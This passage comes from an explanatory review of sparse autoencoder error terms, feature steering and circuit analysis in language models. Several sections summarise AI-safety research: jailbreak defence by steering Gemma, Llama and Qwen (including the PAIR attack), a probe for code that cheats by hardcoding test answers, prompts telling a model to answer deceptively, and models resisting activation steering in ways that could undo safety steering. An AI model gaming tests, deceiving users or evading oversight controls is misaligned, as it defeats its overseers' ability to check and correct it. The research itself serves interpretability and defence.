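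With enough training, the second autoencoder changed the variance explained on general text by less than 1%, but versions trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce it by up to 31%. Retraining the whole first autoencoder on UN debates lowered the FVU on those debates to 15.0%, but raised it on general text from about 28% to 48.5%.

Training on the error may not have been essential. Adding 1,024 new features to the first autoencoder and training only those worked about as well on UN debates and slightly better on chemistry and Russian, though with more features active at each token. The separate autoencoder's main advantage may be that researchers can add or remove it without changing the first one.

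Some of the new features clearly fill gaps. One responds to hydrogen chemistry, while the most similar feature in the first autoencoder is about personal relationships. An error-keeping edit could use such a feature in the usual way, by adding W₂(z₂′ − z₂) to the activation. Koriagin and colleagues tested no edits, so it is unknown whether changing these features changes what the model writes about chemistry.

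### Concepts without a feature

A concept that lies entirely in the error term has no feature for a researcher to change. In an error-keeping edit, the researcher chooses z′ based on z. If z contains no information about the concept, the edit can't remove the concept from the activations that contain it while leaving other activations unchanged. The replacement edit does remove the concept, but only by discarding the entire error term.

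Unlike the decoder in the three-number example, a real decoder has so many features that some combination of them could probably push the activation in almost any direction. But the researcher would have to already know that direction, and the features in the combination would represent other concepts.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without having a separate feature for each concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four designs on artificial data with known features, some much more active than others. All four explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the true features, and the others between 7% and 9%. Larger autoencoders may not solve this. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), some of their extra features represent narrower combinations of concepts that smaller autoencoders already cover.

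Autoencoders can also lack features for concepts that a model can name. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but O'Neill and colleagues point out that Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a concept with more practical importance, harmful intent in a user's request. They trained linear probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Probes on the full activations were nearly perfect. Probes on the reconstructions did significantly worse, even though they were trained on reconstructions, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. No single feature was enough to classify even the training prompts. Training the autoencoder further on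 chat data closed only about half the gap between probes on its features and probes on the full activations. Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, which would make a single feature for it unlikely.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured directly how much of a concept lay in the error term. They used an existing probe for Qwen3-8B that distinguishes correct code from code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. A linear probe's score is a dot product with a weight vector w, so it splits exactly:

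w · h = w · D(z) + w · e

The average margin was 3.84. The reconstruction contributed 1.00 of this and the error term 2.84, or 74%. Tiwari and colleagues then removed the 50 features that contributed most to the probe's score on reconstructions. This changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructions, but only 2.1% on the original activations, where the error term was still present. Someone who checked the edit only on reconstructions would have greatly overestimated its effect. The experiment did not test whether the model itself uses the information in the error term when it writes code.

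The same paper reports a more encouraging result at the layer of Gemma-2-9B that Smith and colleagues studied. The model was told to answer deceptively and then had to label statements true or false. Removing the direction of a truth probe from the activations changed 18.1% of the model's answers. Removing 16 autoencoder features, chosen for their contribution to the probe's score, changed 17.6%, while removing 16 random features changed 0.8%. The autoencoder's features thus gave about as much control over the answers as the probe direction, although its reconstructions had a normalized squared error of 0.21.

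The overall error is therefore a poor guide to whether an editor can reach a particular concept. Error terms can contain information as basic as a subject's grammatical number. If a concept has a reliable linear probe, a researcher can compare w · e with w · h before editing to see how much of the probe's signal the features miss. If most of the signal is in the error term, the researcher can train a second autoencoder on relevant text, or edit the activation along the probe's direction without using features.

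## Steering language models by setting features and keeping the error term

Adding the error term back lets researchers steer a language model with an autoencoder that misses a large part of the activation. The model's behavior can still get worse in other ways, and the error term may include some of what they wanted to remove.

### Clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping a feature, or holding it at a fixed value. At every token, they encoded the activation at the model's middle layer, set one feature to the chosen value, decoded the result and added the original error term. They expressed each value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data.

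Clamping a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum activation made Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to many kinds of programming error. Clamping it to 3 times its maximum made Sonnet predict an error message for a program that had no bug. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum made Sonnet predict the output that a program with a misspelled variable name would have produced without the misspelling. A third feature responds to functions that add numbers. With that feature at 5 times its maximum, Sonnet gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function returns the sum.

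So changing a feature can alter how the model handles a specific task, as well as the topic it writes about. But these were selected examples, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the experiments as qualitative.

Templeton and colleagues also compared features with a steering method that doesn't use them, in seven cases where a feature had steered Sonnet successfully. For each concept, they calculated the difference between Sonnet's average activations on a few texts with the concept and a few without it. Adding a multiple of this difference worked about as well as the feature in two cases and did not steer usefully in the other five. The comparison is tilted toward features, because the researchers picked cases where features had worked and used very few texts. They acknowledge that other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

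### What happens when the feature is silent

Clamping is one of several ways to change a feature while keeping the error term. If z is the feature's current value and w is its decoder direction, the main options are:

clamp to c: h′ = h + (c − z)w

add a fixed amount α: h′ = h + αw

multiply by s: h′ = h + (s − 1)zw

The second feature in the three-number example shows how the edits differ. Its direction is the second coordinate. In the original activation, that coordinate is 4 and the encoder gives the feature a value of 3.6. In an activation without the concept, both are 0. The table gives the second coordinate after each edit.

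| Edit | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4 | 0 |
| Clamp to 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Clamp to 10 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Add 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Multiply by 2 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Multiply by 0, or clamp to 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the feature is inactive, clamping it to 2 and adding 2 to it are the same edit. This is usually the case in steering, because any one feature is inactive on most text. In their first steering examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues clamped features that the prompt had not activated, so they were in effect adding a fixed vector. The autoencoder supplied the vector's direction, but its reconstruction accuracy did not affect the edit.

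Clamping a feature to a modest value can do the opposite of what the researcher intended when the feature is already active. Clamping to 2 raises the coordinate where the concept is absent but lowers it where the concept is present. Clamping to 10 raises the coordinate in both cases but almost eliminates the difference between them, whereas adding 2 preserves that difference.

Multiplying a feature's value doesn't change the activation where the feature is inactive. Zeroing a feature therefore tends to do less damage than turning one up, as long as the encoder detects the concept accurately. The edit does nothing where the encoder misses the concept, and it has unintended effects where the feature responds to other things. Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge feature responds weakly to other landmarks, and the post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most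 of its activations are unrelated to the bridge. The same post warns that zeroing a feature could make the model less capable if other computations use the feature's weaker activations. Zeroing subtracts very little at each token where the feature is weak, but there may be many such tokens.

Clamping the code-error feature to −5 times its maximum pushes every activation against the feature's direction, whether or not the code contains an error. The result shows that the direction affects how Sonnet handles errors, but the edit does far more than remove the feature.

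### What keeping the error term protects

If Templeton and colleagues had dropped the error term, they would have changed the activation even at tokens where the feature already had the chosen value. Their autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so the change could have been large.

In Simai and colleagues' toxicity experiment, Qwen's text stayed usable only when the edit kept the error term. This is an extreme case because their first autoencoder was unusually damaging. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, however, edits that dropped the error term changed the model's choice of verb more often than edits that kept it. Keeping the error term thus protects the model's general performance but can make the edit less effective.

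*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds fixed amounts to a chosen set of features and keeps the error term. Because the decoder is linear, this is equivalent to adding one vector calculated in advance, so the autoencoder doesn't have to run at every token. In tests on four models, the activations from the two procedures differed by at most about 0.0015% of their length. Encoding and decoding at every token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the vector.

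They made an exception for special tokens, such as the markers that begin a text or a chat turn, and left those activations unchanged because the autoencoders had not been trained to handle them. This was probably also sensible because massive activations often occur at the opening marker, and later layers depend heavily on them.

### The cost of making a model refuse

Steering can damage a model even when the error term is kept, because the added vector may affect more than its target. Assogba and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which O'Brien and colleagues amplified features associated with refusal. The model refused more harmful requests, but its scores on general tests such as MMLU fell substantially as the researchers amplified the features more strongly.

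Assogba and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing features more carefully. They compared each harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, looking only at the request's tokens. From 2,020 such pairs, they selected features whose values the jailbreak consistently changed, then added the average difference back as the model ran.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreaks weakened all the top 25 features, and 19 of them never fired on the requests inside the jailbreak prompts. Multiplying those 19 would have had no effect there, so the method had to add to them.

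The researchers tested the method on 12 kinds of jailbreak, seven of which they had not used to choose the features. The table shows each score without steering, with the safest setting that lowered none of the other three measures by more than 10 points, and with the safest setting regardless of how much the other measures fell. All figures are rounded percentages. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and fluency measures how well it writes its answers to harmful requests.

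| Model | Safety | Fluency | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54 → 63 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 20 | 66 → 56 → 26 | 57 → 56 → 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 → 71 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 0 | 81 → 72 → 24 | 72 → 70 → 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 → 74 → 99 | 100 → 96 → 0 | 85 → 78 → 29 | 68 → 67 → 64 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53 → 70 → 99 | 100 → 92 → 6 | 80 → 73 → 30 | 74 → 74 → 73 |

The near-perfect safety scores are misleading because the models barely produce readable text at those settings, and an unreadable answer can't help anyone do harm. Llama's and Qwen's MMLU scores hardly fell, so MMLU would not have revealed the damage in those models. Multiple-choice tests may miss it because errors have little chance to compound when the model doesn't have to write a long answer.

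At the 10-point limit, the method improved safety by 9.4, 14.3, 6.5 and 17.1 points in the four models. A standard steering vector, calculated from average activations without an autoencoder, improved it by 6.5, 13.9, 0 and 4.0 points. Both methods add a fixed vector at the same layer, so the advantage must come from which vector they add. When Assogba and colleagues removed both of their selection steps in Llama, the model again became very safe but nearly useless.

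Steering should also be compared with methods that don't change the model. Using OpenAI's moderation service to block harmful prompts raised safety to between 79% and 84%. This is higher than steering achieved in any of the four models when losses on the other tests were limited to 10 points, although Assogba and colleagues did not measure how many harmless prompts the service would block. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's answers, the service reached only 36% to 39%. Steering reached 63% to 68% in three of the models, but only at settings that allowed losses of up to 25 points on the other tests.

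Stronger steering can also reduce text quality in less sensitive tasks. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B to ask particular kinds of questions about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Stronger steering produced the intended kind more often, until fluency and formatting began to deteriorate. This happened at lower strengths for questions about causes or evidence than for the others. A strength that preserves quality with one feature or vector may therefore be too high for another.

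### Choosing features by what they do

Researchers often choose features by checking which ones are active when the model shows a behavior, but these features may have little influence on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by how closely their activations were related to the model's answer. Zeroing the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing the results, but their broader tests point to the same conclusion.

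The alternative is to estimate the effect of the edit directly. Let F be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer, and let Δ be the change that the edit makes to the activation. For a small edit,

F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ Δ · ∇F(h)

The gradient ∇F(h) gives the rate at which the output changes along each coordinate. One backward pass computes it, so a researcher can estimate the effects of many edits without running each one.

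Guo and colleagues tested how well a gradient and a linear probe predict the effect of zeroing a feature. They used four combinations of model and autoencoder and kept the error term in every edit. When zeroing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's direction in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe probably did worse than guessing because it read only the last token. If a feature was active only at earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which counts as a miss.

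Templeton and colleagues had seen something similar in two examples from Sonnet. The effect of removing a feature had a correlation of 0.12 with the feature's activation and about 0.81 with the gradient estimate.

Guo and colleagues also explain why activations alone can't show how an edit will change a model's output. Suppose the output is x + 5y, but y is 0 in every prompt the researcher examines. An output of x − 5y would fit the data equally well. An edit that increases y would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second. Steering often moves activations in directions that a set of prompts doesn't cover. In the study, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the range of variation in the relevant prompts, although each group had at most 11 prompts and so could cover very little. Guo and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Arad and colleagues from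 2025, as finding that the features most active for a concept are rarely those that most influence the output.

A feature that strongly affects the intended output may also affect many other outputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that steering is not yet reliable enough for debugging models, partly because the same edit can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether researchers could identify features with broad side effects before steering.

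Duan added 300 features, one at a time, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability indicated whether the feature changed the model's predictions consistently across passages. Collateral spread was the number of other features at a later layer that moved by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the predictions. Duan then tried to predict both from information available without steering, such as how closely the feature's direction resembles those of other features, which features tend to be active with it, and how its direction would affect the output if the layers in between were skipped.

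These predictions did better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature fires. Duan then used them to sort new features into groups likely to have few or many side effects, and tested them on new passages. The results differed between the four models.

| Model | Features predicted to be clean were more stable | Features predicted to be clean had less collateral spread |
|---|---|---|
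| GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia-70M | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | Yes, but only a partial benefit |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Yes |

The most useful predictor of collateral spread also varied by model. It was how crowded the feature's neighborhood was in GPT-2 and the direct effect on the output in Pythia. A researcher would therefore have to measure side effects for some features in each new model before predicting them for the rest. Duan used a strength of 1 for every feature, so the rankings may not hold for the much stronger edits that Templeton and colleagues used.

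### Whether better reconstruction gives better edits

If an edit adds a fixed vector and keeps the error term, reconstruction quality can affect the result only through the choice of vector. A better autoencoder might learn more accurate directions, or include a feature that a worse one lacks. But an autoencoder could learn excellent directions for refusal and still reconstruct everything else poorly.

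Assogba and colleagues compared 13 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, an open collection for the Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders for each model came from the same layer but differed in how many features were active at once. Neither this number nor the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) reliably predicted how much steering could improve safety for a given loss of usefulness. The researchers suggest that it matters more whether the autoencoder has useful directions for the task, though they still expect very poor reconstruction to make steering worse.

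The test can't fully separate the two properties, because allowing more active features also improves reconstruction. If better reconstruction helped and less selective features hurt, the two effects could cancel out. A cleaner experiment would compare autoencoders with equal numbers of active features but different reconstruction errors.

Karvonen's fine-tuned autoencoders scored higher on SAEBench's fact-editing test, which is the best evidence so far that improving reconstructions can improve edits. But they did worse on the benchmark's other editing test, and Delisle and Tan's bypass did not make edits to verb agreement more successful.

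AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares autoencoders with other steering methods, and simple baselines did better than the autoencoders. Assogba and colleagues suggest that autoencoders did badly in such studies because the researchers changed too few features and relied too much on automatically written descriptions to find them. Their own method often needed tens or hundreds of features. If they are right, better reconstruction would not have fixed the problem.

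Developers have sometimes put other properties ahead of reconstruction. For its steering preview of Llama 3, the AI company Goodfire used an older autoencoder design even though newer ones scored higher on some standard measures. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* explains that the newer designs seemed to learn some features that were active very often, which could make those features hard to use for targeted edits. Goodfire had not investigated the trade-off in detail.

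In some methods, the error term does affect the steering vector itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start with activations from texts that do and don't show a behavior. They keep only the features that differ most between the two groups, decode them and add back each activation's error term. The difference between the two group averages then becomes the steering vector:

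v = W(z̄₁ − z̄₀) + (ē₁ − ē₀)

Here z̄₁ and z̄₀ are the average values of the selected features, and ē₁ and ē₀ are the average error terms. The error terms allow the vector to include aspects of the behavior that the autoencoder has no feature for. They also let in irrelevant differences between the two sets of texts, which the method was supposed to filter out.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the best filtered vector did better than the ordinary difference between averages for five of six behaviors. For sycophancy, for example, steering produced the desired change on 26% of prompts, up from 16%. But each test had only 50 prompts, so this is a difference of five, and Zhao and colleagues tried four versions of the filter. When they used linear probes to find the vectors, filtering helped with four behaviors and hurt with two. They did not test the same vectors without the error terms, so it is unclear whether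 those terms helped.

### When the error term keeps what the edit should remove

Keeping the error term is most useful when a researcher wants to add a behavior. The new vector only has to be strong enough to influence the model, and the error term helps keep the rest of the computation intact. Removing a behavior is harder, because any part of it that the features missed remains in the activation.

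A negative clamp can sometimes compensate for this. In the three-number example, zeroing the second feature leaves 0.4 of the concept. Clamping the feature to −0.4 removes that as well, because 4 + (−0.4 − 3.6) = 0. But the same clamp moves an activation without the concept from 0 to −0.4. Clamping only when the feature is active would avoid this, but it would miss weak cases. An activation with a second coordinate of 0.3 is below the encoder's cutoff and would stay unchanged.

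No single setting works for both kinds of input, and the problem gets worse as more of the concept lies in the error term. In Tiwari and colleagues' test on code that cheats, most of the probe's signal was in the error term. A much stronger edit to the features might outweigh that signal, but with more side effects. More generally, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) points out that changing a behavior by setting some features does not show that the behavior depends on those features alone.

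Adding a fixed vector to an activation removes no information, because anyone who knows the vector can subtract it and recover the original exactly. A newly trained linear probe would also do as well as before, because it can adjust its offset to cancel the shift. If such an edit makes a model refuse a request, it has changed how the model uses the information about the request without erasing that information.

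### Models that correct themselves

A model may also return to its original behavior after an edit has taken effect. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five models 38 ordinary requests for explanations while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers added a feature related to body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The steering continued throughout, and the second attempt still referred irrelevantly to a law of optics.

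McKenzie and colleagues chose the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a second attempt, so steering caused the second attempts.

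McKenzie and colleagues added a fixed vector, so the size of the reconstruction error had no effect on the edit, unlike in edits that leave part of their target in the error term. For Llama-3.3-70B, they even added features from an autoencoder trained on layer 50 at layer 33, because this gave better results. The model could recover because it still had access to the prompt and the off-topic text it had just written.

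Timing can help a researcher tell why steering failed. If the original behavior is still there in the first prediction after the edit, the edit was incomplete or too weak. If the model first follows the steering and stops following it several sentences later, it is probably responding to its own output. A test that ends after a few tokens would miss the later change.

The researchers also found 26 features that may help the model notice when it has gone off topic. Setting all of them to zero reduced the rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the rate was 4.2% when similar random features were set to zero instead. Only about half of the 26 were more active on off-topic text, and most corrections still happened without them, so they are at most part of the mechanism. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate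 much more, to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that self-correction could protect a model from hostile steering but might also undo steering meant to make it safer. Their experiments steered models only toward irrelevant topics, which make an answer obviously wrong. A refusal is a plausible response to a harmful request, so a model steered to refuse may be less likely to correct itself.

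## Error terms in a subject–verb agreement circuit

Later layers can compute with whatever an edit leaves in the error term. The most detailed study of how they do this examines subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer noun, so the model should prefer "have" to "has". When researchers removed the error terms at the last word, the model lost most of this preference. Restoring about 25 features in two of the model's 26 layers brought most of it back.

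### Features and error terms in one graph

A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that accounts for one behavior. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits out of autoencoder features instead of neurons. They used autoencoders for the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the residual stream, and wrote each activation as D(z) + e, the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error term. Every feature and every error term becomes a node in a graph, with separate nodes for each token position. Without the error terms, the graph would describe a different and less capable model.

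Activation patching measures how much a node matters. Take a prompt x about a "girl" and a matching prompt x′ about "girls", and let m be log P("have") − log P("has"). The researcher runs the model on x but gives one node, a, the value a′ that it has on x′:

effect of a = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

A large positive effect means that the node carries information about the subject's number that the model uses to choose the verb. Marks and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients and kept the nodes whose effects were above a threshold.

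One of their circuits for Gemma has 223 nodes. It includes features that detect the subject's number, features that mark where the relative clause starts and ends, and features that promote one verb form. It also includes error terms, and the researchers could only guess what these terms do from where they appear in the graph.

To test a circuit, researchers remove everything outside it. Marks and colleagues used mean ablation, which sets a node to its average value at that token position over all the prompts. This keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what distinguishes one from another. The faithfulness of a circuit C is then

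F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m now measures the preference for the correct verb. M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0.

The 223-node circuit scores only 0.21, because the researchers kept it small enough to label by hand. About 500 nodes accounted for most of Gemma's performance, while accounting for half took around 50,000 neurons. That comparison overstates the features' advantage, since an error term is a whole vector but counts as one node. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms, the model did much worse however many features the circuit contained. Removing the error terms of the attention and feed-forward layers did less harm.

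The features were necessary too, since removing only a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. This would make sense if the information passes through error terms at some layers and features at others, so that removing either stops it.

### How a small denominator inflates the score

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a project for the research program AI Safety Camp, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at those error terms. They first rebuilt the Gemma circuit with about 1,000 nodes and calculated its faithfulness on each of 50,538 prompts. The average was 0.833, but many scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1.

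The cause is the denominator. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 0 for the fully ablated model and 2.5 for the circuit, which gives a score of 0.5. On a prompt where the model hardly prefers either verb, the three values might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, which gives a score of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Nine prompts like the first and one like the second have an average score of 0.95, although the circuit recovers only half of the preference on nine of the ten.

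Kutsyk and colleagues therefore kept only the 16,433 prompts where m was above 4 for the full model, which means the model gave the correct verb at least 55 times the probability of the wrong one. The circuit's average score fell to 0.526. Even this average describes few individual prompts, because the circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

This doesn't show that Marks and colleagues' scores were inflated, and Kutsyk and colleagues don't claim that it does. Marks and colleagues average m over all the prompts before dividing, which gives 0.51 in the example instead of 0.95.

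### Removing error terms and restoring features

In the published circuit, the error terms at the last word are strongly connected across layers, and they lead to a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. Kutsyk and colleagues guessed that these error terms hold intermediate steps in computing that feature. If so, removing them should ruin the model's choice of verb, and restoring that feature alone should repair it.

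They mean-ablated the residual stream's error terms at the last word in every layer except the final two, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Then they restored chosen features to their values in the intact model while keeping the error terms ablated. The table shows the main results on the filtered prompts.

| Error terms removed at the last word | Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
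| None | None | 1 (by definition) |
| Layers 0–23, set to their average | None | 0.13 |
| Layers 0–23, set to their average | About 25 in layers 18 and 19 | roughly 0.75–0.85 |
| Layers 0–23, set to zero | 100 in layers 16–19 | 1.0 |
| Layers 11–18 only, set to their average | None | 0.3 |

One feature was not enough, so the original guess was too simple. But the result suggests that the model computes features at layers 18 and 19 partly from information that earlier autoencoders leave in their error terms. Once those features have the right values, later layers mostly produce the right verb without the error terms. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

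An edit to the visible features in earlier layers would therefore miss part of the computation. In the three-number example, where h = (3.4, 4, 1), suppose a later layer computes a new feature by adding the second coordinate to three times the third. The original activation gives 4 + 3 = 7. An error-keeping edit that zeroes the second feature gives 0.4 + 3 = 3.4, so almost half of the later feature remains. Most of what remains comes from the third coordinate, which the autoencoder has no feature for.

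Editing at layers 18 and 19 looks more promising, because much of the information has reached the features by then. Kutsyk and colleagues didn't try to change the verb by editing there. The error terms' information about the subject might also explain why Delisle and Tan's edits to verb agreement in this model succeeded more often when they left out the error terms.

But information in the error terms doesn't always spoil an edit. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's profession 67.7% of the time and their gender 81.9%. After the researchers zeroed 43 features they judged irrelevant to profession, the match with gender fell to 51.5%, about chance, and the match with profession rose to 76.0%.

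A new classifier, trained on the edited model's activations using the same biased biographies, matched profession 95.0% of the time and gender 52.4%. This is a fairly demanding test, because gender predicted the answer perfectly in the training data and the new classifier could use any trace of it that remained. Some gender information may still have been present, but the classifier evidently didn't rely on it.

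### What the error terms might contain

Kutsyk and colleagues favor the explanation that the model builds some features over several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Two neighboring layers can work almost in parallel, each writing part of a feature to the residual stream. An autoencoder trained on the activation between them would receive only part of the feature and might leave that part in the error term.

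To look for such features, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs many layers with a single set of features. In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Lindsey and colleagues note that this is only weak evidence, because one layer could produce a complete feature that later layers merely amplify.

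Another possibility is that the error terms contain ordinary features that the autoencoders never learned. Autoencoders can leave much of the variance unexplained. When Li and Subramani used autoencoders of the same size for Gemma's residual stream on several other tasks, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the unexplained fraction ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. Marks and colleagues also remarked in an earlier version of their paper (2024) that circuits made with better autoencoders tended to attribute a smaller share of the effect to error terms.

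One of the artificial tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* weakens Kutsyk and colleagues' argument that it would be odd for about a dozen autoencoders in a row to miss features for something as common as verb agreement. All the true features in that test were equally common, yet three of four autoencoder designs recovered almost none of them while explaining about 67% of the variance. One of the three was JumpReLU, the design of the Gemma autoencoders. The two explanations also overlap, since a half-built feature at layer 14 is itself something the layer 14 autoencoder has failed to learn.

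Kutsyk and colleagues count the score of 0.13 without the error terms as evidence against another explanation, that the error terms contain duplicates. On this explanation, training leaves an older, cruder mechanism for agreement in place alongside a newer one that the features capture. The model should then do reasonably well without the error terms, which is hard to reconcile with such a low score.

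The error terms may contain nothing specific to the task. Removing them from 24 layers may simply produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, causing later layers to malfunction. The restoration experiment can't rule this out, because it gives the later layers the correct feature values regardless of what had made them wrong.

The patching results are better evidence that the error terms carry information about the subject. Replacing an error term with its value from the other prompt pushes the model toward the other verb, which general disruption wouldn't explain. One of the study's authors made this point to a reader who had suggested disruption, but still called disruption a plausible explanation. Swapping in error terms from other prompts in the same dataset would help distinguish the two explanations. If the error terms matter because they carry the subject's number,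 swaps between prompts with the same number should do much less harm than swaps between prompts with opposite numbers. If the problem is unfamiliar activations, the number should make little difference.

Setting the error terms to zero is the same as passing on the unedited reconstruction. Kutsyk and colleagues expected this to be further from normal than adding an average error term, but feature restoration worked better after zeroing than after mean ablation. When they removed error terms from short runs of layers and restored nothing, zeroing did more harm. They take this as a hint that the error terms hold information common to all the prompts, such as sentence structure, because mean ablation preserves it and zeroing removes it.

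Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect comes from the linearly predictable part of the error, which would favor missing features.

### Self-repair and other caveats

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate for its absence, an effect called self-repair. Removing the error terms from a few consecutive early or middle layers left Gemma with a faithfulness above 0.7, about the same as removing comparable features. Removing them from eight neighboring layers did much more damage than removing features, even when the features had a larger total estimated effect. Self-repair might explain why removing error terms from fewer layers seemed fairly harmless, but Kutsyk and colleagues consider the comparison too noisy to prove that error terms behave differently from features.

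Interactions between neighboring layers make such experiments harder to interpret. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. If a researcher removes one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction may shrink as well, which would make the total effect look small. Because of these corrections, a signal that changes from layer to layer also isn't necessarily a feature the model is still computing.

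Kutsyk and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and partial, and they don't fully agree with each other about cross-layer superposition. The restoration experiments cover one model, one kind of sentence and mainly one token position. A side experiment also shows how easy it is to overestimate what the error terms contain. Linear probes trained on them first seemed more accurate than probes trained on full activations, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers used a better training method.

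### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the restoration experiment, but Li and Subramani tested its finding about features on other tasks. They fixed every error term at its value from the unedited run and zeroed the features that recurred across examples of a task, 226 on average. Gemma lost all of its accuracy on addition and between 55% and 72% on three sets of multiple-choice questions. So features can be essential even when every error term keeps its original value. However, fixing the error terms may understate the effect of an ordinary edit, because it gives later layers information from the unedited run.

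In a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, zeroing the 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing the most important features for each sentence lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary from sentence to sentence. An edit based on features common to many prompts can therefore fail to change the computation even when the necessary features exist.

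Kutsyk and colleagues had planned to test cross-layer superposition directly with a crosscoder for Gemma, but many of its features never became active. A well-trained one might not have settled the question either. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models, including Gemma-2-2B. They hid one layer at a time from the crosscoder and measured how much each feature's activation changed. They summarized the result as

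coherence = (sum of the changes over all layers) / (largest change for any one layer)

which is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. The average was only about 2. The same ratio calculated from the sizes of the decoder weights was above 7, which makes the gradual pattern that Lindsey and colleagues saw in such weights even weaker evidence for features built over many layers.

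Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the coherence by tying weights across layers and randomly hiding layers during training. But that training rewards features for drawing on several layers, so the higher coherence doesn't show that the model itself builds them that way. The new design left 14% of Gemma's variance unexplained, compared with 13% for separate autoencoders for each layer and 22% for the standard crosscoder.

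## Replacing a model's layers with transcoders

Sparse autoencoders decompose the activations between a model's layers into features, but they don't make the layers' computations easier to interpret. A transcoder can replace a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output from a few active features. Its error is therefore a mistake in computing that output, rather than in copying an activation as with an autoencoder.

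### Imitating one layer

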